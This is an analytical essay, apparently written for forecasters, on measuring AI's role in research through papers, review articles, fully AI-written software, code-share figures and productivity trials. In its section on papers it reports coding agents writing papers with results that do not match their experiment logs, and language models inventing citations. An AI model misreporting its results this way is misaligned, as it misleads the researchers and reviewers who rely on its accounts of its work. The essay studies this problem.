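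Manifold's market *Will AI Research Be Mostly Autonomous By June 1 2027?* comes closer to what forecasters want to know. Three judges will review the top 20 AI papers published in December 2026 and decide whether the researchers mainly gave an agent a single high-level goal and left it to do the rest. In March 2026, traders put the chance of a yes at 11%. The judges will have to rely on what the researchers disclose, because they can't tell from a finished paper who had the ideas or rescued a failing experiment.

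### How much AI is already in papers

Papers with AI contributions are far more common than papers with AI authors. The organisers of NeurIPS ran a text detector called Pangram on submissions to the conference's 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. Of 969 submissions, 273 (28.2%) got the maximum score, which means that the detector found AI-generated text in every passage it examined, though not that AI had written every word. NeurIPS had required these papers to be substantially human-written and allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar changes.

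The same detector identified only about 1% of the papers that ICLR accepted for 2026 as AI-generated. Part of the gap may come from comparing all the submissions to one venue with only the accepted papers at another. It is also easier to have AI write an opinion than a report of experiments. A detector measures who wrote the prose, which is the least important part of a paper for judging whether AI contributed to the research. It would give a low score to a study that an AI agent designed and ran if a person wrote it up, and a high score to a person's own study if AI rewrote the text.

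Mathematicians increasingly disclose AI contributions to their papers, and Quanta Magazine reported that about half of new mathematics papers did so by late November 2026. The figure includes both papers where AI contributed a minor lemma and papers where it contributed a complete proof, but it shows that AI involvement is now common.

A paper on minimum spanning trees shows how large an undetected contribution can be. A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects every point in a network, such as the least cable needed to join a group of towns. Computer scientists had sought for decades a method that finds one without random choices, in time proportional to the size of the network. On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted such a method. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra) "with minimal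 human intellectual intervention". The three researchers verified, simplified and clarified the result, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen" (November 2026).

This paper would not have counted under Kalshi's rule, because its three authors are human and it was a preprint. A text detector might have missed it too, because people reworked the argument. Yet AI contributed far more to it than to the workshop paper on arithmetic, since the problem was harder and the answer more valuable. AI's contribution is known only because the three researchers disclosed it. Aaronson writes that this way of using AI has become standard in the field.

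### What an acceptance is worth as evidence

Peer review was unreliable long before AI-written papers arrived. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent some of its submissions to two separate committees. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. Reviewers also miss things that a simple check would catch. ACL rejected more than 100 papers it had already accepted for its 2026 conference after finding that they cited literature that doesn't exist.

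This noise matters more when papers are cheap to produce. Clune estimated that the AI Scientist's workshop paper cost about $140 and took at most 15 hours. If each paper from such a system had a 5% chance of acceptance, a company that spent $5,600 to produce and submit 40 of them would have an 87% chance of at least one acceptance. If it announced only its successes, the public would learn that the system had passed peer review but not that it usually fails. Sakana's team deserves credit for reporting its two failures and the number of drafts it discarded.

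Reviewers who see only the manuscript are easier to satisfy than those who look at the underlying work. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three commercial coding agents write 117 computer science papers for about $9 each. An AI reviewer that saw only the text gave the papers by one agent, Claude Code, an average score of 5.45, about the same as the 5.42 it gave to human submissions to ICLR 2025 after weighting for the conference's acceptance rate. When other AI reviewers could also inspect the code and logs, Claude Code's average fell by 0.85.

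Zhang and colleagues then checked the papers by hand. They found that 5% of the papers by OpenAI's Codex, 31% of those by Claude Code and 77% of those by Kimi Code contained results that didn't match the experimental records. They judged that none of the 117 papers would have been good enough for a leading conference.

Kirgis and colleagues replaced anonymous reviewers with people who knew the research question thoroughly. They took two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made public, and gave an AI agent the central question of each. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on calls to its language model, and computing power for experiments. Those researchers then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

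The agents, running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8, completed all the engineering without help, but the authors gave their papers only 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They asked AI reviewers for criticism, as instructed, and received much of the criticism that the human graders later gave. But they responded mainly by adding caveats to their findings when they should have redesigned their studies. A repeat of one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems.

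Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. The models tested are no longer the best. GPT-6.2 Astra produced the ideas for the spanning tree algorithm less than four months after Kirgis and colleagues published their results. It might still fail their test, because an algorithm comes with a proof that people or software can check, whereas the agents in the test had to decide for themselves what evidence would answer the question and when to start again. Much of the work of improving AI models requires similar judgment.

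Even a very good paper doesn't necessarily make AI systems better. Conference reviewers look for work that is new, sound and interesting to other researchers, while a company training a large model needs changes that save computation or improve results at full scale. The AI Scientist's successful paper tested a small network on artificial arithmetic problems and reported that the method didn't work. The team also had an earlier version of the system try to improve small language models, which is closer to what AI companies do. It had trouble finding real gains because researchers had already optimised the task heavily, and some of its apparent improvements came from letting a model see the text it was supposed to predict.

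AI companies may never submit the most useful results to conferences, because they have commercial reasons to keep them secret. AI could therefore speed up AI progress without writing any papers, and a rapid increase in AI-written papers could leave the pace of progress unchanged.

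## Review articles written by AI

A review article summarises and assesses the published research on a topic. Computer scientists usually call it a survey. In medicine, the most rigorous kind is the systematic review. Its authors choose a question and set rules for which studies to include in advance, try to find every study that fits, and often combine the results statistically.

A review article is an attractive milestone for AI because it requires no laboratory or experiments, so a system that can read the literature has most of the resources a human author has. Writing a good review requires thorough knowledge of a whole field, and if a leading journal publishes it, editors and referees have already judged its quality.

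Review articles are an imperfect measure of AI's contribution to research because they contain no new results. AI could write excellent reviews without being able to design an experiment or get one to run. A review can still help researchers choose what to work on, but only if it does more than list what others have found.

### Finding and sorting the studies

AI tools are still weak at searching for studies. In *Are AI Tools Killing Review Articles?*, the librarian Aaron Tay describes checking an AI search tool, Undermind, against published systematic reviews. In about eight minutes, it found between 30% and 80% of the studies in them. That is enough for many purposes, but a systematic review that misses a fifth of the evidence can reach the wrong conclusion. In February 2026, the company Elicit reported finding 85% with a stronger model.

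Tay expects another problem, finding papers on broad questions that cross disciplines, to last longer. Undermind's disappointed users had mostly asked such questions. The relevant papers don't share a vocabulary, and the tool's searches stuck to established terms. A good search requires already having an idea of how the pieces of the field might fit together.

AI does much better when it is given a set of candidate papers and written rules for sorting them. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* compares a system called otto-SR with graduate-level researchers.

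| Task | otto-SR | People |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant papers kept | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Irrelevant papers rejected | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Data copied correctly from the studies | 93.1% | 79.7% |

At these rates, if a search returned 10,000 papers, of which 100 were relevant, otto-SR would keep about 97 of the relevant papers and people would keep 82. Each would let through about 200 irrelevant papers.

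The team then had otto-SR repeat and update 12 reviews by Cochrane, an organisation known for rigorous systematic reviews in medicine. Cao, who presented the work at a conference in May 2026, reported that this took two days, compared with about 12 work-years by traditional methods. otto-SR found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews, though some of the extra studies may have been published after those reviews. With the new data, the results of two reviews became statistically significant and the result of one was no longer significant.

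Cao calls otto-SR's performance "superhuman", which is fair for sorting papers and copying data. But Cochrane reviewers had already chosen the questions, and people checked otto-SR's output before it went into the new calculations.

*Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?*, a two-year blinded evaluation, is more cautious. When AI read full papers to decide which to include, it kept at least 99% of the relevant ones but rejected only 6% to 22% of the irrelevant ones. The researchers had tuned it to avoid missing relevant papers, so people still had to reject most of the irrelevant ones. They concluded that AI was a very strong aid to experts but "not yet" an independent agent.

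### Comparisons with expert-written reviews

Sorting papers by fixed rules is a small part of writing a typical survey in AI research. The author also has to group the work in a way that helps readers understand it, decide which results to trust and point out what is missing.

*LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested these skills by asking 105 researchers with experience of writing papers about AI to compare pairs of anonymous drafts on topics they knew. For each pair, they chose the draft they would rather use as a starting point. AI drafts won 208 (23%) of the 904 comparisons with human drafts that produced a winner.

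Zhao and colleagues also calculated chess-style ratings for each system. The standard formula for such ratings roughly estimates how often the best AI system, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, would beat a human draft on each criterion.

| Criterion | Human lead in rating points | Implied win rate for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Citations support the claims | 29 | 46% |
| Coverage of the literature | 155 | 29% |
| Structure | 180 | 26% |
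| Suggestions for research | 249 | 19% |
| Overall usefulness | 220 | 22% |

GPT-5.2 nearly matched people at supporting its claims and was furthest behind at suggesting what to study next, the part of a review that would help AI research most. But two experts who judged the same pair agreed about those suggestions only 56% of the time, compared with 86% for overall usefulness.

Asai, He and colleagues (2024) built OpenScholar, a system that finds relevant passages in 45 million papers, drafts an answer from them, criticises the draft and searches again to fill the gaps. Sixteen experts compared its answers with those written by doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers for 108 research questions. The experts preferred OpenScholar's answer 70% of the time when the system ran on GPT-4o, but preferred the answer from GPT-4o alone only 32% of the time.

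OpenScholar's answers were 2.4 times as long as the human ones, which might have influenced the experts. When the team cut a sample of them to roughly human length, the experts still preferred them or called a tie in 75% of cases, about the same as before. The bigger limitation is that the human answers took only about an hour each to write, whereas a full review can take months. The team says such systems cannot fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature, according to a press summary by Nature Asia (2026).

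In *DeepSurvey*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared full surveys written by their system with surveys written by people. The system reads whole papers, while many earlier ones read only abstracts. It sorts the papers into clusters, compares them within each cluster and examines the code that accompanies them. Experts who didn't know which survey was which preferred DeepSurvey's 83% of the time.

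This result rests on only 24 judgments, so it covers few topics, and Zhao and colleagues' much larger test should count for more. But the two results conflict less than they seem to. Zhao and colleagues also tested two systems built for writing reviews, and those systems' ratings imply that they would beat human drafts 35% to 39% of the time. DeepSurvey is a newer system of this kind. The models in both tests are well behind the best models of December 2026, so current systems may do better than either test suggests.

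Results that rely on AI judges deserve less trust. The experts in Zhao and colleagues' study ranked the human drafts first, but when a language model judged a sample of the same matches, it gave the human drafts a rating of 310, near the bottom, and GPT-5.2 a rating of 2,490.

### Invented and misused citations

Language models often make up references when they write them from memory. When Asai and colleagues tested GPT-4o without search, 79% of the papers it cited in computer science and 95% in biomedicine did not exist. The smaller model they trained for OpenScholar made up none in the same test, because it worked from retrieved papers.

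Invented references are rare in published surveys. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) checked the references in 50 recent surveys about language models and found that 13 of 9,012 (0.14%) were fabricated. Two of the surveys contained 11 of the 13. An earlier version of the study reported that 17% of citations could not be traced, but most of those citations were to real papers whose details the software had garbled when reading them from PDF files.

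Many of the fake references İlter found were hard to detect because they combined parts of real publications. One gave the correct identification number of a well-known paper, Self-Refine, but listed invented authors and added "with GPT-4" to the title. Software that only looks up the number would accept it.

Fake references are rare but becoming more common in computer science. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found references to nonexistent work in nearly 300 papers from three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them from the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) counted 3 invented references at a computing education conference in 2025 and 17 in 2026, after checking each by hand. NeurIPS accepted at least 53 papers with fabricated citations in 2025, about 1% of the papers it accepted, according to *Compound Deception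 in Elite Peer Review* (2026). Errors can also spread when researchers copy references from each other. *GhostCite* (2026) found the same erroneous title in 16 papers.

Citations to real papers that don't support the claims attached to them are harder to catch. DeepSurvey checks each citation against its source as it writes, yet an AI judge found that the cited papers adequately supported only 63% of its claims, compared with 50% for the best competing system. AI judges make mistakes here too, but if the 63% figure is roughly right, experts preferred surveys in which about a third of the claims lacked proper support.

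Readers easily miss faults in review articles written by AI. In *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026), researchers had a language model choose the most relevant papers on a topic and write a review of them. The review seemed competent at first, but only someone who knew the field could see its problems, and fixing them meant reading the papers.

### Journals and other gatekeepers

As of December 2026, no leading journal appears to have published a fully AI-written review. The closest case is *Automated literature research and review-generation method based on large language models* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025), published in *National Science Review*. Their software drew on 343 articles to write reviews of research on catalysts for making propylene from propane, and experts checked the content. But the published paper is about the method and has 12 human authors, with the AI-written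 reviews as examples. The claim that these reviews match or exceed human quality is based entirely on assessments by AI judges.

The lack of a documented case is weak evidence about AI systems' ability to write review articles, because many leading review journals don't take open submissions. The Annual Reviews journals invite their authors, and the Nature Reviews journals commission most of their articles. Editors choose people with a reputation in the field, which an AI system doesn't have, and publishers' rules generally bar AI from being an author. An AI-written review could therefore appear in these journals mainly if an invited expert had AI write it, and the public would know only if the expert admitted it.

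AI-written reviews matter for Metaculus' question about an AI-written paper in a top-50 journal. Reviews attract many citations, so review journals do well in SCImago, the citation-based ranking that the question uses. *Nature Reviews Molecular Cell Biology*, for example, regularly ranks near the top. A review seems the easiest way for the question to resolve yes because it needs no discovery, although many of the journals that would count only accept submissions by invitation.

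arXiv, where most AI researchers post their papers before peer review, announced on 31 October 2025 that its computer science section would consider review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had accepted them (*Attention Authors*, 2025). 404 Media quoted arXiv as saying that it received hundreds of reviews a month, that language models had made them easy to "churn out on demand", and that many were "little more than annotated bibliographies". arXiv described the change as stricter enforcement of an existing rule, to which its moderators had made exceptions for reviews of particular interest.

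The rule makes the number of AI-written reviews on arXiv a misleading measure of AI progress for forecasters. Before language models, a coherent survey of 200 papers was good evidence that its author had read most of them. Now that anyone can generate one, its appearance on a website is evidence of very little, and sites whose operators care about quality have raised their requirements. As a result, the number of AI-written reviews on arXiv probably surged and then fell sharply, even though the models kept improving throughout.

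Stricter journal standards can make an acceptance more informative, depending on what they test. Nazarovets and Suchikova (2026), in *Review Articles, Generative AI and the Remaking of Scholarly Infrastructure*, distinguish descriptive reviews, which summarise a field, from "reflexive" ones, which interpret it and propose where it should go. They expect journals to lose interest in descriptive reviews because AI can produce them so easily. Interpretation is what AI did worst in Zhao and colleagues' test, so if editors demand more of it, an AI-written review that satisfied them would be impressive.

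aiXiv, at the other extreme, is a preprint server that welcomes AI-written papers and has AI reviewers decide within minutes whether to accept them. An AI-written review article there would be little more evidence that AI is contributing to research than one on a personal website.

### How a blind comparison could work

Experts can compare AI-written and human-written reviews without involving a journal's admission rules. Zhao and colleagues' method is a good basis for testing whether AI can write a review for a leading journal, but it would need some changes.

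The organisers could ask journals for 50 reviews that they have accepted but not yet published, so that no AI system could find the human version online. That was a risk in LitReview Arena, because the topics came from well-known published surveys. The AI system would get the same brief, length limit and literature cut-off date as the human author. It would have one attempt per topic and no help from people, so that nobody could generate 20 drafts and submit the best.

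Specialists who had not worked on either version would read both, in random order and in the same format, and say which they would rather publish. They would also guess which one AI wrote. If they usually guessed right, their opinions of AI might be affecting their choices. Other checkers would look up a random sample of each review's citations and decide whether the sources supported the text, because the DeepSurvey results suggest that readers' overall preferences don't capture how well a review's citations support it.

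The organisers should announce the pass mark in advance. If AI and human reviews were equally good, AI would win between 36% and 64% of 50 matches about 95% of the time. A win rate of 23% or 83% would therefore show a clear difference, but 55% would not. The test would be expensive, because comparing two full reviews carefully could take an expert most of a day.

AI-written reviews could win such a comparison without helping anyone do better research. Yang and colleagues tried to measure that benefit directly. They gave an AI coding agent eight hours to improve neural networks that solve equations from physics. The only literature it had was a survey written by DeepSurvey, a competing system or humans, and in some runs it had none. With the DeepSurvey survey, the agent reduced the error to 1.5%, compared with 3.8% for the best published method. It didn't beat that method in any other condition.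 However, the team ran each condition only three times and reported the best run, so luck could explain much of the difference.

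## Software written entirely by AI

Software is in one way easier to judge than a paper or a review article, because a program has to run and, if it is for sale, people have to want it. Writing code is also a large part of the daily work at AI companies. For both reasons, a commercial app with code written entirely by AI is an attractive milestone. The app-store question on the 2023 list is one version of this test, but almost every term in the test needs to be defined.

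### What "entirely" and "commercial" could mean

Almost all apps use code that their makers didn't write. A small shopping app might have 5,000 lines of its own and depend on libraries (packages of ready-made code) that contain hundreds of thousands of lines. Developers still say they wrote such an app. Holding AI to a stricter standard would be odd, so a sensible rule for deciding whether AI wrote all of an app ignores libraries.

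A developer who finds a bug can fix the code by hand or tell the model what is wrong, and the program ends up the same. A ban on hand-written code therefore partly tests whether the developer is patient enough to have the model make every correction.

Such a ban also doesn't account for how much of the design came from the developer. Someone who wants an app that splits restaurant bills may accept whatever the AI writes, or may spend weeks describing every screen and rejecting most of the code. In the second case, the AI does little more than translate English into a programming language.

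"Commercial" could mean that the app has a price, that somebody has bought it, or that it earns enough to support a business. Anyone can put a price on an app, so the word means little unless its definition sets a minimum number of users or a minimum revenue.

### How one market defined the test

Manifold's *Neural Nets will be able to design, code and distribute whole apps* asked whether AI would do this by the end of 2025, and its rules deal with most of these problems. AI had to write at least 99% of the code. People could ask for changes in plain language, especially to pass on requests from users. They could also do 10% of the other work, such as putting the app online, plus anything an AI isn't permitted to do, such as arranging legal ownership.

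The app also needed 100,000 users, 10,000 users who paid $1 each, or 1,000 who paid $10 each. Both payment thresholds come to $10,000, but a single customer who paid $10,000 for a to-do list that everyone else thought was garbage would not count. A bad app that went viral because an AI had made it would not count either. The commenter who suggested a threshold of this kind argued that borderline cases would be unlikely, because no app would pass if AI could build only toys, and many would if it could build serious apps.

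The rules still have a large gap, because they don't limit how much a person may request in plain language or how closely that person may check the code. An experienced engineer who dictated the design of every function would satisfy them. The 10% allowance is also hard to apply, since few developers record the work they do besides coding.

Manifold traders put the chance of a yes at 36% at one point and at 29% later. The approaching deadline may explain some of the fall, and traders may also have doubted that anyone would prove the 99% figure. Only about 30 people had traded, so the price is weak evidence of what forecasters in general believed.

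AI can now read documentation well, but in the best-documented cases of AI-written software, people still work out what users want. The need for people partly supports a commenter who had called software written entirely by AI impossible, arguing that 90% of the effort in designing an app goes into reading documentation and communicating with people.

A stricter market, Manifold's *When will an AI develop, maintain and evolve by itself*, makes it easier to see how much the person contributed. The developer must publish every prompt, and the prompts may not contain human-written code except sample requests to the app. Rerunning the prompts must produce an app with the same features. The AI must also maintain and further develop the app. These rules would be worth copying, although the market's forecast is almost useless because it has only four traders.

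### Products that AI has written

The most detailed account of such a product is OpenAI's *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026). It describes a small team at the company that started with an empty repository (the store that holds a project's code) in late August 2025 and banned itself from writing code by hand. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote everything, including the tests, the documentation and the tools for releasing new versions.

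Five months later the repository held about a million lines. Three engineers had directed most of the work, and the team had grown to seven. The team had merged about 1,500 pull requests (proposed changes to the code). Hundreds of people inside OpenAI had used the product, some daily, and outsiders were testing an early version.

The engineers chose what to build, turned users' feedback into conditions that a change had to meet, and checked the results. When Codex got stuck, they worked out what it was missing, such as a tool or a written explanation, and had Codex add it. They could review the code but didn't have to, and over time they handed almost all reviewing to other agents. By the end, Codex could reproduce a bug, record a video of it, write a fix, record another video showing that the fix worked, and merge the change, all from a single prompt. Some runs lasted more than six hours,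 often while the engineers were asleep.

Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long. That is hard to reconcile with the million lines. If three engineers worked for all five months, the same work by hand would have taken 12.5 person-years, at 80,000 lines per person per year. Even if all seven engineers had been there from the start, the rate would be about 34,000 lines a year, far more than most programmers finish. Most likely, people would have built the same product with much less code. The million lines also include documentation.

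The product used public libraries, and Codex had a few existing templates to start from. In some cases the engineers found it easier to have Codex rewrite part of a library than to work around behaviour it couldn't inspect. On any ordinary reading, AI wrote the whole product, but OpenAI wasn't selling it.

Anthropic released Claude Cowork to the public in January 2026. It lets people who don't program have Claude work with their files and web browser. Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, told Fortune (2026) that the team built Cowork in about a week and a half, largely with Claude Code. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork was built in under two weeks using Claude Code*, Cherny said that Claude Code had written "pretty much" all of the code. But the team had already explored ideas and built prototypes, and Cowork builds on Claude Code, so the week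 and a half covers only the last part of a longer project.

Anthropic estimates that AI wrote roughly 90% of the code in Claude Code, as reported in Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* (2026). Cherny also said that Claude wrote every line of code Cherny personally shipped in December 2025.

| Product | AI's share of the code | Users | Why it would not have settled the Manifold market |
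|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal product | All | Hundreds of staff and some outside testers | Too few users |
| Claude Cowork | "Pretty much" all | The public | Launched after the deadline, with no exact share |
| Claude Code | About 90% | The public | Below 99% |

It is unclear how the market resolved. A smaller developer may have met the market's conditions in 2025 without much notice, and its creator would then have had to decide whether to believe the developer's account.

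On a loose reading, AI had reached the milestone by January 2026 at the latest, because a company had by then released a product to the public with practically all of its code written by AI. An app that meets Manifold's conditions very probably exists by now too, because OpenAI's team showed that AI can write all the code for a large product, and selling a product to 100,000 people doesn't require humans to write code.

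A strict reading of "written entirely by AI" would require AI to choose, design, check and maintain the product without people. None of the three cases comes close. Lopopolo writes that people "always remain in the loop" and warns that other teams should not expect the same results without first building similar tools.

### The share of new code that AI writes

Companies more often publish the share of their new code that AI writes. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approved it (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines added to Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

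In its amended filing to go public, Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, the Chinese financial news site 金融界 reports in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). OpenAI's figure of 100% covers only one product.

Surveys of the wider industry produce lower numbers. *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) takes its 47% figure from a 2026 survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools. Sonar, another toolmaker, surveyed 1,149 technology professionals, who estimated on average that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" 42% of their code in 2025. A developer who rewrote half of an AI's draft might count that code in Sonar's survey but not in one that asked about code generated by AI alone.

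Company figures depend just as much on what is counted. A company can count the suggestions developers accept as they type, the lines that end up in the shared codebase, merged changes, or every line anyone produces, including one-off scripts that never enter the codebase.

In a hypothetical week, an engineer merged ten code changes totaling 1,000 lines. An AI agent wrote eight of the changes, which totaled 500 lines. The engineer wrote the other two, also totaling 500 lines, but accepted an AI tool's suggestions for 200 of those lines. The agent also wrote 4,000 lines of scripts to convert files and draw graphs, which the engineer deleted after use.

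| What the company counts | Calculation | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Merged lines by the agent | 500 of 1,000 | 50% |
| Merged lines by the agent, plus accepted suggestions | 700 of 1,000 | 70% |
| Merged changes by the agent | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| All lines by the agent, including scripts | 4,500 of 5,000 | 90% |

All four figures are accurate, but none of them measures how much time the engineer saved. The two changes written mostly by hand may have been the difficult ones and taken four days out of five.

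The same distinction was central to a dispute over Anthropic's own figures. In March 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That autumn he said this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, but when the interviewer asked about all of the company's code, he said it was true of many teams but not uniformly. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated that AI wrote about 50% of merged lines across the company, and that the share was probably closer to 90% if one counted all code that was at all useful, such as scripts that ran once.

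Anthropic has since explained that its leaders' estimates of "90% or more" included scripts and experimental code, whereas its figure of more than 80% covers only merged lines. It considers the lower figure conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's work and some of the remaining lines were generated by other software, not typed by people. Redwood Research was therefore right that the two counts differ, and Amodei's prediction was too early by the stricter one. The filing's 90% figure is for September 2026, 18 months after the prediction. "Contributions" may also be a different unit from merged lines, in which case the increase from 80% to 90% since May is partly due to the change of unit.

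The more important disagreement is over what a high share of AI-written code implies about productivity. Redwood Research guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. One reader replied that a gain of less than fourfold would be surprising, because engineers at a good company are still responsible for the quality of what they merge. Both could be right about different code. For example, an AI-written tool for browsing experimental results may meet every standard yet save little time, because nobody would have bothered to build it by hand.

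### Defects and upkeep

If AI-written code breaks more often or is harder to change, repairs use up part of the time saved in writing it. *AI Coding Writes 75% of Google Code but Fails Security* (Blake, 2026) cites a 2025 report by the security company Veracode in which AI-generated code passed security checks 55% of the time. This figure is hard to interpret without the pass rate for people doing the same tasks, and the models tested are now old.

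*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) provides better evidence on ordinary working conditions. It uses records of 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, from 718 firms. The firms adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare changes at firms that had just adopted a tool with changes over the same period at firms that hadn't.

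Coding productivity rose with both simple assistants and agents, but the gain in finished software was smaller. At firms that adopted agents, the obstacle was code review. Reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. The increase in revisions suggests that the agents' first drafts were often worse than people's, though reviewers may also ask for more when they know that a revision takes a colleague almost no effort.

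OpenAI's team had trouble maintaining the code because Codex imitated whatever was already in the repository, so bad patterns spread. For a while the engineers spent every Friday, a fifth of their week, cleaning up what they called "AI slop". They then wrote down rules for good code and had agents regularly search for violations and propose repairs. A person could review most of these repairs in under a minute. This supports the view that better tools can fix many of the problems AI creates. But the product was only five months old, and Lopopolo says the team doesn't know how the structure of such a codebase will hold up over years.

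The models have also improved. According to Anthropic, many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than their own in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though opinions varied. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. Another copy of Claude judged which attempts succeeded, so the increase is more reliable than the percentages themselves.

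Anthropic also has an automated reviewer read every proposed change. The company tested this reviewer on its past code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of the claude.ai website. People had missed all of those bugs, so this is a real gain, but about two-thirds of them would still have got through.

The reply that later models and review tools reduce defects is therefore at least partly right. The best evidence for it comes from companies that sell those models and tools, but these companies also have the newest models and the most experience with them. Chen and Stratton cover a much wider range of firms, most of which probably use AI with less preparation than OpenAI's team did.

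### From apps to AI research

An app with entirely AI-written code shows that AI can do software engineering. This matters for AI research because engineers build the systems that run experiments, and a model that can maintain a million lines of product code can probably maintain much of the code for those systems too. Some apps also contribute to research directly. For example, Anthropic's researchers use Claude Code in their work, so when Claude improves Claude Code, it improves a tool for building the next Claude. A bill-splitting app doesn't contribute in this way, even if AI wrote all of it.

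Research code is harder to check than an app because it can run without errors and still give wrong results. When a button in an app does nothing, a user complains, and an agent like Codex can record videos of the fault and the repair. In the AI Scientist's successful workshop paper, more than half of the test examples also appeared in the training data. The program didn't crash or show an error, so someone had to suspect the results and look for the problem.

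Tests on code that trains models come closer to what forecasters want to know. Anthropic gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI model, and asks Claude to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

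The factor of 52 depends heavily on how inefficient the original program was, and Anthropic warns against expecting the same speedup in real training. The comparison between models is sound, since they all started from the same code. But the task has a fixed goal and an automatic score, and coding agents do best on tasks of this kind.

Anthropic also describes a routine software upgrade at the company that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines with very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option that was causing the crashes, and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours and would normally have taken two or three days. Anthropic chose the example, so it doesn't show how often Claude succeeds, but it does show AI doing a part of AI research that writing an app would not test.

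Writing code is only one stage of the research. In September 2026, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase. That month, the company said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D work, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The two percentages measure different things, so they can't be subtracted from each other. But a forecaster who used the share of code to estimate the share of research led by AI would have arrived at more than three times the company's figure.

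## How much faster researchers work with AI

Researchers have tried to measure how much faster people finish their work with AI, since the share of code that AI writes does not show this. They have timed people with and without AI, asked them how much it speeds them up, and counted what they produce. The best-known results are a 19% slowdown, a threefold gain in speed and an eightfold rise in code. These results differ partly because AI improved between measurements and partly because the methods measure different things.

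### Timing developers

In a randomised controlled trial, chance decides which people or tasks get AI, so AI should be the only systematic difference between the two groups. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR ran with AI tools from February to June 2025. METR recruited 16 developers who worked on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, and paid them $150 an hour. The average project had 1.1 million lines of code, and the average developer had worked on it for five years.

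Each developer listed real jobs that the project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI for each job. The 246 jobs took two hours on average. When developers could use AI, they mostly worked in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Setting the list before the coin toss mattered because AI can lead people to write longer code or split one job into several, which would look like higher productivity in a simple count of lines or changes.

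The jobs took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

Screen recordings showed that developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five: too much optimism about AI, the developers' deep familiarity with their projects, the size of those projects, the AI's unreliable output, and its lack of information about unwritten conventions. They warned that AI might well speed up work on new or unfamiliar code.

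The slowdown result is now out of date. According to Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, and a year later Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take a person 12 hours. One of the trial's participants wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that it would be a mistake to cite the result even three months later. The participant also kept important or daunting jobs out of the study for fear of having to do them without AI, so the trial may have missed some of the jobs where AI helped most. METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 that found signs of a speed-up, but so many developers refused to work without AI that METR considers the data unreliable.

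The finding about self-reports has held up better. The developers could tell which jobs would be long, and their forecasts for individual jobs correlated fairly well with the actual times (about 0.6, where 1 would be a perfect match). But they did each job only one way, with or without AI, and misjudged how the other way would have compared. Anyone who estimates their own uplift has to make the same comparison, which probably gets harder as people forget how long the work took by hand.

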